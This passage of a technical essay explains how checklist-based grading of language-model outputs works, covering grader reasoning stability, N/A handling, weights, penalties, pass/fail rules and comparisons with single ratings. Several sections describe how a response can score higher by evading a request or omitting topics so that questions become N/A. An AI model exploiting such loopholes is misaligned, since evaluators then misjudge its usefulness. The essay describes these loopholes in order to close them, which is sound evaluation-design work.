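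This makes it hard to check a grader by reading its reasons. For HelloBench, Que and colleagues had three people read 200 scores with the grader's reasons and mark whether each evaluation was reasonable. The people accepted 93% of GPT-4o's evaluations, 91% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 83% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Que and colleagues preferred this method to having people grade the responses themselves, since a person and a model may understand a question differently. But a plausible reason can persuade a reader to accept a wrong score, so these figures probably overstate accuracy. Having people give their own verdicts before seeing the grader's would be a harder test.

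Hwang and colleagues also found that the Llama models leaned towards Yes and OpenAI's models towards No, though by less than 2.5 percentage points. This bias matters more for a checklist, where Yes is always the better answer, than for a set of questions where Yes is sometimes better and sometimes worse. On a checklist, a tendency to say Yes can only raise the score, so its effects don't cancel out across questions.

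Checklists can't avoid negative wording entirely, because a question about a fault has to take a form like "Does it avoid blaming the customer?" The effect of wording is another reason to use the same checklist for every model. For a very important question, the evaluator could ask it both ways and have a person check the responses where the answers conflict.

### The same verdict for different reasons

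A grader can also give different reasons when the wording stays the same. Shergadwala (2026) measured this in *The Stability Trap* with two human-resources tasks, writing an employee's performance review and a career vision statement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 wrote 320 responses for 80 invented employees, and the same four models then acted as graders.

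Each grader judged every response 90 times at temperature 0, which makes a model choose the most likely next piece of text and so should keep its output nearly constant. Each task had eight questions with a checkable answer and seven about style. The grading prompt contained the original instructions, the response, a list of questions and a request for a justification before each answer.

To compare the reasons, Shergadwala first reduced each one to its core. For a word-count question, the core was the number the grader reported. For a question about specific content, it was usually the text the grader quoted. For a question of style, it was the grader's statement without filler words. A small language model then turned each core into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering program grouped the cores whose lists were nearly identical. The stability of the reasons is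 the share of the 90 gradings that fell into the largest group.

The verdicts hardly changed. Average agreement across repeated gradings was above 99% for both tasks and both types of question. The lowest figure that Shergadwala singles out is 88.6%, for the smallest grader on a question that combined two requirements, whether the first sentence contained both the employee's name and the review period. The reasons varied far more:

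| Question | Gradings that gave the most common reason |
| --- | --- |
| Is the performance review within 200 words? | 19% |
| Is the vision statement within its word limit? | 30% |
| Is the vision statement action-oriented? | 35% |
| Does the review avoid absolute terms such as "always"? | 47% |
| Does the review have a constructive tone? | 71% |
| Is the headline a punchy slogan? | 83% |
| Does the statement name at least two of the listed skills? | 92% |
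| Does the review include at least two of the listed project examples? | 96% |

The word-count results show most clearly that a grader can repeat a verdict while giving different evidence for it. A grader might count 185 words the first time it grades a response and 192 the second, and answer Yes both times because both counts are under 200. At least one count is wrong. The verdict is still right if the response is well under the limit, but the same error could reverse the verdict for a response of 198 words. Someone who checks only whether the verdicts repeat would miss the counting error.

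The 19% figure may make the counting look somewhat worse than it is, because Shergadwala grouped reasons so strictly that 155 words and 156 words counted as different reasons. A grader that was always within one or two words of the truth could still get a low score. The experiment also measured only repeatability, not how many of the verdicts were correct.

Shergadwala suggests that the graders invented counts to justify verdicts they had already reached. But the grading prompt put the justification before the answer, so it is just as likely that the graders miscounted and then gave the verdict that matched their count.

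Varied reasons are much less worrying for questions of style. The grader might call a vision statement action-oriented once because it contains "transform" and another time because it contains "lead". Both reasons are sound if both words are there, and a person asked twice might also pick different examples. The strict grouping probably also separates some reasons that differ only in phrasing. Shergadwala treats these results as a failure of reasoning, but that conclusion is too strong without a check on whether the reasons were true.

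The practical way to test a reason is to check whether the response supports it. This is easy when the reason quotes the response, because a program can confirm that the quoted words appear there. It is harder when the reason is only a general statement, such as that the tone is constructive.

### Leave counting to code

Some questions don't need a model grader. Language models can miscount words because they process text in chunks called tokens, which often don't match whole words, and have no built-in counter. A program can count the words in the delay email and get 43 every time. Shergadwala recommends using code for anything a program can verify exactly, such as word limits, valid JSON and required phrases, and keeping the grader for things like tone and meaning. Newer models may well count better than the four in the experiment, but they would still cost more to run than a few lines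 of code and could still be wrong.

Pan and colleagues also suggest using rules to check format. In their test, four graders correctly answered between 67% and 86% of the questions about format structure. They did about as well on other questions, but a program could have avoided many of the format errors.

Questions that combine a requirement code can check with one that needs judgment should be split. One HelloBench question is whether a response is "exceptionally rich and detailed, with no fewer than 500 words". Code should check the length, and the grader should judge the detail. The code's result can then go into the checklist as an ordinary Yes or No.

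Code can check a requirement only if the requirement is exact. A search for "two weeks" misses paraphrases and ignores a "not", just as the word-overlap metrics do. The grader should still judge whether the email states the delay, because that depends on meaning.

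## How do the verdicts, including Not Applicable, become one score?

The simplest score is the yes rate. If a response gets $Y$ Yes verdicts and $N$ No verdicts, then

$$\text{yes rate} = \frac{Y}{Y+N}$$

The delay email scores 4/5, or 0.80, on its original checklist when the one N/A is left out. Counting the N/A as a Yes would give 5/6, or 0.83, and counting it as a No would give 4/6, or 0.67.

### Three ways to count N/A

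The choice can change which response scores highest. The email got N/A on the question "If it offers compensation, does it say how to claim it?" Suppose two other emails get the same verdicts as this one on the other five questions, but both offer compensation and only one explains how to claim it.

| Email | N/A left out | N/A counted as Yes | N/A counted as No |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offers compensation and explains how to claim it | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
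| Offers no compensation | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Offers compensation but doesn't explain how to claim it | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Counting N/A as No in effect makes compensation a requirement, which the prompt never asked for. Counting it as Yes gives the email credit for an explanation it didn't have to include. Leaving the question out is a compromise, equivalent to giving it the response's average score on the other questions, which is 0.80 here.

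*ELEVATE-GenAI* (Fleurence, Dawoud and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist that people use to assess how fully a health economics study reports its use of language models. Its optional scoring system gives each of ten areas the full 3 points if the study reports it clearly or if it is not applicable, 2 if the reporting is ambiguous, and 1 if it is missing. Full marks for N/A are reasonable for a study with no sensitive data, which shouldn't lose points for saying nothing about privacy. But relabelling a missing area as N/A gains 2 points, so it matters that Fleurence and colleagues ask users to justify each exclusion.

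One product can handle inapplicable criteria in two ways. AWS's documentation page *Amazon Nova Premier* contains grading prompts for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running and testing language models. The "Following instructions" prompt has a "Not applicable" option, which produces no score, for when the user gave no explicit instructions. The "Logical coherence" prompt has no such option, and the grader should give the top rating when a response needed no reasoning.

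### Gaining by saying less

If the evaluator leaves N/A out or counts it as Yes, a response can score higher by avoiding a topic. Suppose a medical checklist has ten questions, and six of them apply only if the response recommends a drug. One response recommends a suitable drug and satisfies the four general questions and four of the six drug questions, for a yes rate of 8/10. Another just tells the patient to see a doctor. It could satisfy the same four general questions and score 4/4, because the harder drug questions are left out.

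*TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of models that conduct online medical consultations, prevents this by using the patient's case, not the response, to decide which parts of a treatment plan apply. If the case calls for medication and the model recommends none, that normally counts as unacceptable, but not when the model leaves out only secondary treatments, such as those that relieve symptoms. A separate grader assesses any advice the case doesn't call for, and its judgments don't count toward the pass rates for the individual parts of the plan.

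In the Bedrock prompt for following instructions, N/A also depends only on the user's request, so a response can't make the question N/A. However, AWS tells the grader to answer Yes if the response is purely evasive, so a model that evaded the request for a delay email would get full marks for following instructions. The completeness prompts on the same page are better because they have the grader check whether the available information justifies the evasion.

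Leaving N/A verdicts out of the score is a sensible default if the evaluator decides in advance which questions apply. When that isn't possible, the evaluator should publish the number of N/A verdicts beside the yes rate. A model that scores 0.90 with half its questions marked N/A may just have given responses with less content than a model that scores 0.85 with none.

If every verdict is N/A, the yes rate is 0/0, which is undefined. The Autorubric software gives a score of 0 in this case, which makes an unmeasured response look like the worst possible one. Recording the score as missing and reporting how often this happens is better. A checklist that can end up with no applicable questions also has a design fault. Every checklist needs at least a few questions that always apply, so that an empty response gets No verdicts instead of a missing score.

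### "Does not apply" and "cannot tell"

A grader may be unable to answer a question that does apply. If the checklist asks whether the email gives the right order number, but the grader can't see the order, the verdict should be "cannot tell". N/A would be wrong, because the question applies and the grader only lacks information. The evaluator should supply the missing information, reword the question or ask a person. If both cases share one label, the evaluator can't tell from the verdicts which questions need this repair.

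Autorubric has a verdict called CANNOT_ASSESS for this purpose. Its default prompt gives missing attachments and garbled text as examples, and tells the grader to use the verdict rarely and never for a response that simply fails the question. The evaluator chooses how to score it. With four Yes verdicts, one No and one CANNOT_ASSESS, the settings give these results:

| Setting | Treatment of the question | Score |
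| --- | --- | --- |
| SKIP (default) | Left out | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| ZERO | Given a value of 0 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| PARTIAL | Given part of a point, here 0.5 | 4.5/6 = 0.75 |
| FAIL | Treated as a failure | 4/6 = 0.67 |

ZERO and FAIL give the same score on an ordinary question. They should differ only on a question that deducts points for a fault, where ZERO deducts nothing and FAIL deducts the full amount.

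SKIP is the fairest setting when the grader is at fault, and FAIL suits cases where wrongly passing a response would be dangerous. PARTIAL is harder to defend because half a point for an unanswered question looks the same in the total as half a point for a half-good response.

Graders vary a lot in how often they choose such options. Rao and Callison-Burch checked Gemini 3 Flash on 100 chatbot responses. One question, about how specific the response was, allowed N/A when the user's request didn't call for concrete recommendations. The reference labels, which a language model had written, included nine N/As. The grader gave 16, and six matched. According to the labels, the grader therefore dropped the question from ten responses where it applied and kept it for three where it didn't.

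In their later comparison of graders, Rao and Callison-Burch included a question about whether a chatbot recovers from its own errors. GPT-5.6 Luna chose "Cannot assess / not applicable" for 11 of 25 conversations, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 14 and Gemini 3.8 Flash for 20. Leaving these out would base the graders' averages on 14, 11 and 5 conversations, which are quite different samples. People also chose N/A in 29 of 125 ratings, mostly with a note that the chatbot had made no error.

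The same graders never used CANNOT_ASSESS on the two datasets that had only yes/no questions, about 1,200 questions. The wording may explain the contrast, since "not applicable" fits a conversation without errors and "cannot assess" doesn't. But the datasets and instructions also differed, and Rao and Callison-Burch note that they didn't run a test to separate these causes.

There appears to be no controlled study in which the same graders answer the same questions with and without an N/A option, so it is unclear whether offering one makes scores more accurate. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, let graders answer yes, no or n/a and skip the n/a items. They compared grading with and without checklists, but every checklist came with the n/a option, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. An evaluator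 who offers N/A should have a person check a sample of the N/A verdicts.

### Questions of the form "if X, then Y"

A grader can answer the compensation question by reading the email, but other conditions depend on facts outside the response. For example, a company might tell a model to recommend promotion in a review if the employee is eligible. If the review doesn't recommend promotion, the model either correctly left it out because the employee was ineligible or ignored the instruction. A grader that can't check eligibility can't tell which.

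Shergadwala calls this problem "Counterfactual Blindness", and he excluded all conditional questions from his experiment on repeated gradings because of it. That was reasonable because he was testing whether verdicts repeat, not how good the responses were. An evaluator measuring quality would lose too much by excluding them, because conditional instructions are often the most important ones, such as telling a user with chest pain to call an ambulance.

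The best solution is to determine whether a question's condition is met before grading. The evaluator knows which prompts mention chest pain, so they can include "Does it tell the user to call an ambulance?" only in the checklists for those prompts. When the condition depends on private data, such as an employee's eligibility, the evaluator can put that fact in the grading prompt.

If whether a question applies depends on the response, the evaluator can split the question in two. For example, the grader answers whether an email offers compensation and whether it says how to claim it. A program then marks the second question N/A if the email offers no compensation, and leaves the first out of the score. This makes it easy to tell whether a mistaken N/A came from misreading the email or misunderstanding the instructions.

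Some questions apply only under a condition they don't state. In one dataset that Rao and Callison-Burch used, the question is whether a chatbot's reply makes good use of a given fact, but for 18 of the sampled replies there was no fact to use. The human raters' majority verdict was Yes for all 18. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasons, had no N/A option for this question and in effect answered No for 16. The raters seem to have counted "does not apply" as Yes and Jev as No, so they could disagree on nearly all of these replies without disagreeing about their quality.

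### Weights

A yes rate gives every question the same influence. To make some questions count more, the evaluator gives each question $i$ a weight $w_i$ and calculates

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $v_i$ is 1 for Yes and 0 for No, and the sums cover only the questions that count.

Suppose one email states the delay but gives no reason, while another gives a reason but never says how long the delay is. If their other verdicts are the same as the original email's, both have a yes rate of 0.80. If stating the delay has a weight of 3 and every other question a weight of 1, the first email scores 6/7, or 0.86, and the second 4/7, or 0.57. The weighted scores better reflect how useful the emails are to the customer.

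Giving every question equal weight is also a choice, because a topic with more questions then counts for more. If the evaluator splits "Does it say what the customer can do next?" into one question about changing the order and another about cancelling it, that topic counts twice. Many questions about minor details can also outweigh one about the main point.

Even large differences in weight may not stop a response from scoring well when it misses the most important criteria. ResearcherBench, a set of research questions on which Rao and Callison-Burch tested Autorubric, has 931 criteria with weights of 1 for useful extras, 2 for supporting points and 3 for core findings. Only 14% of the criteria are core findings, and they make up 23% of the total weight. A response could miss all the core findings and still score about 0.77 on average if it met every other criterion. The weights do have the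 side benefit of giving less influence to the verdicts that graders dispute most, since two graders agreed on 74% of the verdicts about extras and 81% of those about supporting points and core findings.

People usually set weights by judgment, but they can sometimes estimate them from human scores. Rao and Callison-Burch did this for chemistry exam answers that teaching assistants had graded. The weights that best reproduced the assistants' total scores from their yes/no verdicts were nearly all close to 1 or 2 points. For three of the four exam questions, these weights explained at least 98.5% of the variation in scores. The fit was this close because the assistants were adding up points. Ratings based on a general impression would probably give much less tidy weights.

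### Penalties

A checklist can also deduct points for faults. *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning in finance and law, has criteria with positive scores for things a response should contain and negative scores for things it shouldn't. One example of a negative criterion is discussing a section of the US tax code that has nothing to do with the prompt. Autorubric combines the two kinds like this:

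$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points earned} - \text{points deducted}}{\text{total points available}}$$

Only the positive criteria count towards the total points available.

If "avoid" questions carry penalties, a response can't earn points on them by saying nothing. When the two "avoid" criteria on the Alzheimer's checklist become penalties, a blank response scores 0 out of 13 instead of 5 out of 18. The response that wrongly claimed the treatments work earns 7 points and loses 3, so its score falls from 0.50 to 4/13, or 0.31. Another solution, from Tkachenko and colleagues, is to replace a question like "Does not fabricate data" with one about whether the response uses the values given in the prompt.

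The drawback is that Yes now means a worse response on some questions and a better one on others, and the two kinds are easy to mix up. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models write operational plans, corrected the direction of thirteen negative items after experts had already worked with the checklists. The plain share of Yes verdicts would also reward faults, so the evaluator has to score penalty questions separately or reverse their verdicts.

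Penalties can push a score below zero. Autorubric raises negative scores to 0, but *MA-Bench* keeps them because a floor would hide the behaviour the penalties are meant to detect. On the Alzheimer's checklist, a response that did nothing except claim the treatments work and cite invented trials would lose 5 points and score −0.38. With a floor at zero, it would score the same as an empty response. Keeping negative scores seems better for comparing models. *MA-Bench* also reports the plain share of items passed, which is easier to interpret.

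### Partial credit

Some evaluators give half credit when a response partly meets a criterion. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) divides 100 points equally among the criteria that apply. For some aspects of a response, it gives full points for meeting a criterion, half for partly meeting it and none for leaving the matter out, and it subtracts half for getting the matter wrong. In one example with seven criteria, each worth about 14.3 points, a response met one, partly met three and omitted three. Its score was 35.7, from 14.3 points for the first criterion and about 7.1 for each of the next three.

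The same response would score 14 if partly meeting a criterion earned nothing, and 57 if it earned full credit. Under the original rule, which sensibly scores wrong medical advice lower than missing advice, the response would also score 14 if the three omissions had been errors.

Under the grading prompt in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a partly met criterion scores 0. This strict grading keeps the verdicts simple but can hide real differences. An email that says the order is "delayed by a while" would get the same No as one that never mentions a delay. But half marks add another boundary for graders to disagree about. It may be better to ask separately whether the email says the order is late and whether it says by how long.

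### When every question must pass

Under an all-must-pass rule, a response passes only if no question is answered No. This suits tasks where any failure makes the response unusable, as when a medical answer gives the wrong dose. It is also very sensitive to grading errors. Suppose a response deserves a Yes on all $k$ questions, and the grader wrongly fails each with probability $e$. If the errors are independent,

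$$P(\text{pass}) = (1-e)^k$$

Suppose a response passes only if every verdict is yes, and the grader wrongly answers no 5% of the time. With ten questions, a perfect response passes with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60, so the rule rejects about four in ten perfect responses. With 20 questions it would reject nearly two thirds. These rates assume that the errors are independent. For ten questions, the share that passes could be as high as 95% if the errors always fell on the same responses, or as low as 50% if no response had more than one error. The average yes rate would be 0.95 in every case.

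The rule also magnifies differences between graders. In *The Patent Lottery* (2026), two graders applied a five-question checklist to the same 1,400 simulated patent examinations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an average of 4.79 Yes verdicts out of 5 (96%) and GPT-5.6 Sol gave 3.93 (79%), a gap of 17 percentage points. The gap grew to 54 points for the share of examinations that passed every question, which was 81.0% with Sonnet and 27.2% with Sol.

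The size of an improvement can also depend on the scoring rule. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model to score higher on Autorubric checklists, then tested it on 81 prompts. The average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30. When a different grader judged new responses, the average rose from 0.772 to 0.795, but the number of perfect scores rose only from 25 to 26. The first test therefore showed a 43% increase in perfect scores and a 5% increase in the average, but the increase in perfect scores nearly disappeared in the second test.

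N/A verdicts create a loophole here too, because a response that gets only N/A verdicts passes without a single Yes. To prevent this, the evaluator should require a Yes on certain questions. It often makes sense to apply the pass/fail rule only to a few essential questions, such as whether the email states the delay, and to report the yes rate for the rest. *TeleMedBench* reports both kinds of result, with separate rates for individual parts of the treatment plan and the rate at which consultations meet a whole set of passing conditions.

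### Combining scores from many prompts

Most evaluations cover many prompts, and there are two common ways to combine the results. The evaluator can calculate a yes rate for each prompt and average the rates, or pool all the verdicts and calculate one rate. For $P$ prompts, these are

$$\text{per-prompt average} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{Y_p}{Y_p+N_p} \qquad \text{pooled rate} = \frac{\sum_p Y_p}{\sum_p (Y_p+N_p)}$$

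They can rank models differently when some checklists are longer than others. Here are two models tested on an email with five questions and a financial report with 25:

| | Email | Report | Per-prompt average | Pooled rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 5/5 | 15/25 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Model B | 3/5 | 20/25 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Model A has the higher per-prompt average, but Model B has the higher pooled rate, which gives the report five times as much weight as the email. InFoBench uses the pooled rate.

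The per-prompt average is usually the better choice, because users care whether a model handles their request, not how many questions someone wrote about it. Also, if a model avoids a topic and gets several N/A verdicts on a prompt where it does badly, that prompt counts for less in the pooled rate. Pooling makes more sense when each question matters equally, for example when each is a separate legal requirement.

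If a model answers each prompt several times, the evaluator should average the scores for each prompt before comparing models, as *MA-Bench* does. Otherwise a prompt with ten answers would count ten times as much as a prompt with one.

### What a yes rate of 0.80 means

A yes rate of 0.80 means the grader answered Yes to 80% of the counted questions. It doesn't mean the response is 80% as good as a perfect one, that 80% of its statements are true, or that 80% of readers would be happy with it. Two responses that score 0.80 can differ greatly in value, as with the email that gives no reason for the delay and the one that doesn't say how long the delay is.

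The score also depends on how hard the questions are. If the evaluator added "Is the email in English?" and "Does it have a greeting?", the delay email's score would rise from 4/5 (0.80) to 6/7 (0.86), even though the email hadn't changed. Similarly, a model that scores 0.80 on emails and 0.60 on financial reports isn't necessarily better at emails than at reports, because the checklist for the reports may be harder.

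A yes rate is easier to interpret alongside other rates from the same checklist. For example, the evaluator could grade an email by an experienced customer service agent and a deliberately poor one. If the agent's email scored 0.85 and the poor one 0.30, a model's 0.80 would look good. If the poor email scored 0.75 instead, the checklist would barely separate good emails from bad ones, and 0.80 would be weak evidence that the model's email was good.

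## Does a checklist agree with people, and across graders, better than a single rating?

A checklist usually agrees with people, and across graders, better than a single rating does, but the size of the advantage depends on the task and the grader. The improvement is clearest across graders, who agree with each other more when they answer yes/no questions than when they give ratings. Agreement with people improves less, and some graders do as well or better with a single rating.

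### CheckEval's experiment

Lee and colleagues tested CheckEval with 12 models from around 2024 as graders, ranging from 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-4 Turbo. The graders scored the summaries in SummEval and the dialogue responses in Topical-Chat, both of which include human ratings of four qualities.

The experiment compared the checklist with two rating methods. In G-Eval, the grader works through written evaluation steps and gives each quality a single score, from 1 to 5 for summaries. SEEval is similar, but the grader writes a brief explanation before giving its rating. With the checklist, the grader answered 20 to 35 questions about each quality, and the score was the share of "yes" answers.

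This table shows how well the graders agreed with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

| Graders | Summaries: G-Eval | Summaries: SEEval | Summaries: checklist | Dialogue: G-Eval | Dialogue: SEEval | Dialogue: checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 12 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Large open models (70–123 billion parameters) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
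| Medium (22–32 billion) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Small (7–9 billion) | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| OpenAI's GPT models | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.54 |

The checklist did best in every row, but the small models still agreed poorly. On dialogue, their agreement was 0.17 with the checklist, barely above the 0.16 with SEEval.

Agreement with people rose less. Averaged over the 12 graders, the rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.40 with G-Eval to 0.48 with the checklist on summaries, and from 0.48 to 0.55 on dialogue. The checklist did better than G-Eval for every grader on summaries, and on dialogue for all but Qwen2.5 72B (0.62 with G-Eval, 0.59 with the checklist) and Mistral Small (0.58 and 0.47). On QAGS, a third collection that tests whether summaries are faithful to their source, the checklist did better for nine graders and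 worse for Qwen2.5 72B and both Gemma 2 models.

Most of the improvement on summaries came from graders that had done badly with ratings. Mistral Small's correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.45, GPT-4o's from 0.32 to 0.50 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.24 to 0.41. These three account for nearly two thirds of the total gain. The two best raters improved little, Mistral Large from 0.52 to 0.55 and GPT-4 Turbo from 0.51 to 0.52. An evaluator whose grader already rates well can therefore expect only a small gain in accuracy. The choice of grader matters less with a checklist, since the standard deviation of the 12 correlations fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

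GPT-4o's low starting point is odd, because the cheaper GPT-4o mini reached 0.45 with the same rating method. The cause may be that Lee and colleagues limited G-Eval's replies to 20 tokens. A grader that began with an introductory phrase could have been cut off before giving its score. If that happened often, part of the checklist's advantage came from a formatting problem.

### The gain depends on the quality being judged

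The averages hide large differences between the four qualities of a summary. The correlations below are averages over the 12 graders, calculated from the detailed results:

| Quality | Correlation with people: G-Eval | Correlation with people: checklist | Graders that did better with the checklist | Agreement between graders on the checklist (alpha) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | 0.44 | 0.57 | 12 of 12 | 0.42 |
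| Fluency | 0.23 | 0.39 | 11 of 12 | 0.44 |
| Consistency with the source | 0.48 | 0.51 | 5 of 12 | 0.30 |
| Relevance | 0.45 | 0.45 | 3 of 12 | 0.76 |

The graders agreed with each other far more about relevance than about anything else, yet nine of the 12 matched people better with a single rating than with the checklist. High agreement between graders shows that they apply the questions in the same way, but people may apply them differently.

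A small human study is consistent with this. Three people answered the relevance questions for 100 summaries, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53. When Lee and colleagues added the answers of the three large open models, kappa for all six was 0.49. The three models alone had a kappa of 0.88 on the full collection, so they seem to share tendencies in how they answer that people don't.

The same three people also applied the whole checklist to 20 summaries. Their yes rates had a correlation of 0.69 with the original human ratings, and the large models' yes rates had correlations of 0.72 to 0.73 with the three people's. The sample is small, but it suggests that grader errors don't explain all of the gap between checklist scores and human ratings, because people also get somewhat different results from the two methods.

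One reason a checklist can disagree with people is that raters don't always follow the written definitions. SummEval defines fluency by the absence of problems such as bad formatting and ungrammatical sentences, but the raters often judged overall readability instead. Among poor summaries, the checklist correlated less with human fluency ratings than G-Eval did, and Lee and colleagues suggest this mismatch as a possible cause. They also found that the strict yes/no questions about use of the given facts often gave poor dialogue responses uniformly low scores, while G-Eval's ratings could still separate bad responses from very bad ones.

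Weighting the questions didn't help much either. When the researchers used a fifth of the human ratings to estimate how much each question should count, the correlation rose for two graders and fell for the other ten.

### Is it fair to compare agreement on verdicts with agreement on ratings?

Two graders have more ways to disagree on a five-point scale than on a yes/no question, so the comparison may be unfair to ratings. An appendix to the CheckEval paper addresses this objection by converting G-Eval's ratings to yes/no. In one version, a 3 out of 5 counts as No, and in the other it counts as Yes. The table shows Fleiss' kappa, using whichever conversion gave the higher agreement:

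| Graders | Summaries: converted ratings | Summaries: checklist | Dialogue: converted ratings | Dialogue: checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 12 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Large open models | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Medium | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Small | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| GPT models | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

On summaries, a large gap remains for most groups of models. On dialogue, the gap nearly disappears for the GPT models and is zero for the small models. The answer format therefore explains some of the original difference, but not all of it. Lee and colleagues conclude that a large gap remains in every group, which these results don't fully support.

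For the converted summary ratings of all 12 graders, alpha stays at 0.11 while Fleiss' kappa is 0.28, so the checklist's advantage looks larger with alpha. But the two statistics should be almost identical for a large, complete set of yes/no answers, as they are for the checklist. Missing or unreadable ratings were probably handled differently in the two calculations. Until someone explains the mismatch, the kappa figures are safer to use, and they show a much smaller advantage than the headline rise from 0.09 to 0.48.

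A deeper problem is that agreement means something different for each method. A rating covers the whole response, while a verdict covers one question, and some questions are easy. Suppose a checklist has two questions, and every grader answers Yes to the first and No to the second for every response. If the researcher pools the verdicts, kappa is 1. Yet every response scores 0.5, so the checklist can't tell a good response from a bad one. Agreement about which questions are easy could partly explain relevance's high alpha.

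A fairer test would compare whole scores. It would measure how closely two graders' yes rates agree on the order of the responses, and how closely their ratings do. This would show directly whether changing the grader changes which response scores higher.

### A second test on the same data

*Ask, Don't Judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method, BinEval, on the same three collections. A language model lists the requirements in the task's instructions and turns each into yes/no questions. The grader answers each question independently, and the score is again the share of yes answers. BinEval matched or beat G-Eval and UniEval, the earlier method that asks one yes/no question per quality.

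According to a blog summary, NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, BinEval with Claude as the grader had an average rank correlation with human ratings of 0.563 on SummEval, the highest of the methods compared. It led on coherence, consistency and fluency, but G-Eval with GPT-4 led on relevance. BinEval's lead on QAGS was narrow. These comparisons use different models as graders, so Claude may account for some of BinEval's lead. CheckEval's experiment is better in this respect because it tested every method with each grader.

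Relevance was a weak point for both checklist methods. When the BinEval researchers used disagreements between scores to revise the grading prompts, results improved for the other three qualities but not for relevance. This may be because a relevant summary has to include only the most important points, and a list of equally weighted questions doesn't capture that selection well.

In CheckEval, splitting coherence, a broad criterion, into yes/no questions helped a lot, but most graders judged consistency better with a single rating. These results conflict with NotesByLex's suggestion that concrete criteria such as factual consistency gain more from being split up than broad ones such as relevance.

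### When the checklist only guides an overall judgment

In the study by Furuhashi and colleagues, graders answered the checklist questions and then either picked the better of two responses or rated one response from 1 to 5. This overall judgment didn't have to follow from the checklist answers, so the study tests whether a checklist helps a grader judge responses, not whether the yes rate is a good score.

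GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways:

- from a basic prompt
- with the likely answers in mind
- with half as many questions as the basic checklist
- with one and a half times as many
- by criticising and rewriting its own draft
- with a prompt from an earlier study

Eight graders, ranging from 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-4o, judged every case ten times with and without the checklists. The pairs of responses came from LLMBar, which includes pairs designed to mislead graders, and the 250 single responses came from InFoBench.

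The researchers also tried using a checklist only where it seemed necessary. A grader first judged each case ten times without a checklist, and they graded the case again with a checklist only if those judgments varied by more than a set amount.

Eight graders and six kinds of checklist gave 48 combinations for each task. When graders compared pairs, using the checklist selectively improved results by a statistically significant amount in 20 of the 48. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B improved with all six kinds, Qwen2.5 7B with five and Qwen2.5 32B with three. The other four graders showed no significant improvement with any. When graders gave ratings, none of the 48 combinations improved significantly.

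Checklists had some value for comparing pairs, since six of the eight graders did worst without one. But the best way to write the checklist varied with the grader and the task. An evaluator can't know in advance which of the six ways will work best, so each grader's best result makes checklists look more useful than they would be in practice.

### Were the harmful questions bad questions?

Furuhashi and colleagues then took the checklists that had clearly worsened agreement with people, removed one question at a time, and graded the responses again. They counted a question as harmful if removing it brought the grader closer to the human judgment. By this test, 42.0% of the questions in these checklists were harmful for LLMBar and 40.7% for InFoBench.

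These percentages overstate the problem. The test counted any improvement, however small, and most of the changes were small. Even if removing a question had only a random effect, it would bring the grader closer to people about half the time. The analysis also used only one grader, Qwen2.5 7B, the smallest of the eight, and a larger model may understand questions that confuse it.

They read the questions with the largest harmful effects and found more than 85% of them reasonable. Of the reasonable questions, 77% matched ones people had written. For example, one checklist for rewriting an email included a question about whether the email kept a professional tone throughout. The prompt explicitly requested a professional tone, yet removing the question brought the grader's rating closer to the human rating.

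Furuhashi and colleagues take this as a sign that human ratings are inconsistent. That is plausible, but the grader could also have answered a good question wrongly, or given it too much influence on the final rating. Telling these explanations apart would require human answers to the individual questions. Until then, an evaluator shouldn't delete a sensible question just because the scores match human ratings better without it.

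### When one set of instructions does better

The strongest evidence for simpler grading comes from *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND. It compared five grading methods, using five graders and four sets of expert-scored work. It measured error as the average distance between the grader's score and the experts', as a fraction of the scale, so an error of 0.12 means the grader was off by an average of 12% of the scale.

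The simplest method puts the task, the scoring guide and the response into one prompt and requests one score. The closest to a checklist makes a separate call for each item, gets a yes or no, and adds up the results. On 48 answers to specialist biology questions, the errors were:

| Grader | One call for the whole answer | One call per item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |
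| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |

The three smaller models did better with separate calls, and the two larger ones did slightly worse. Most of these differences are within the margin of error. More importantly, the single prompt also contained a checklist, because the experts' scoring guide was already a list of one-point items. The result is therefore mostly about whether to ask the questions together or separately, not whether a checklist works better than a general impression.

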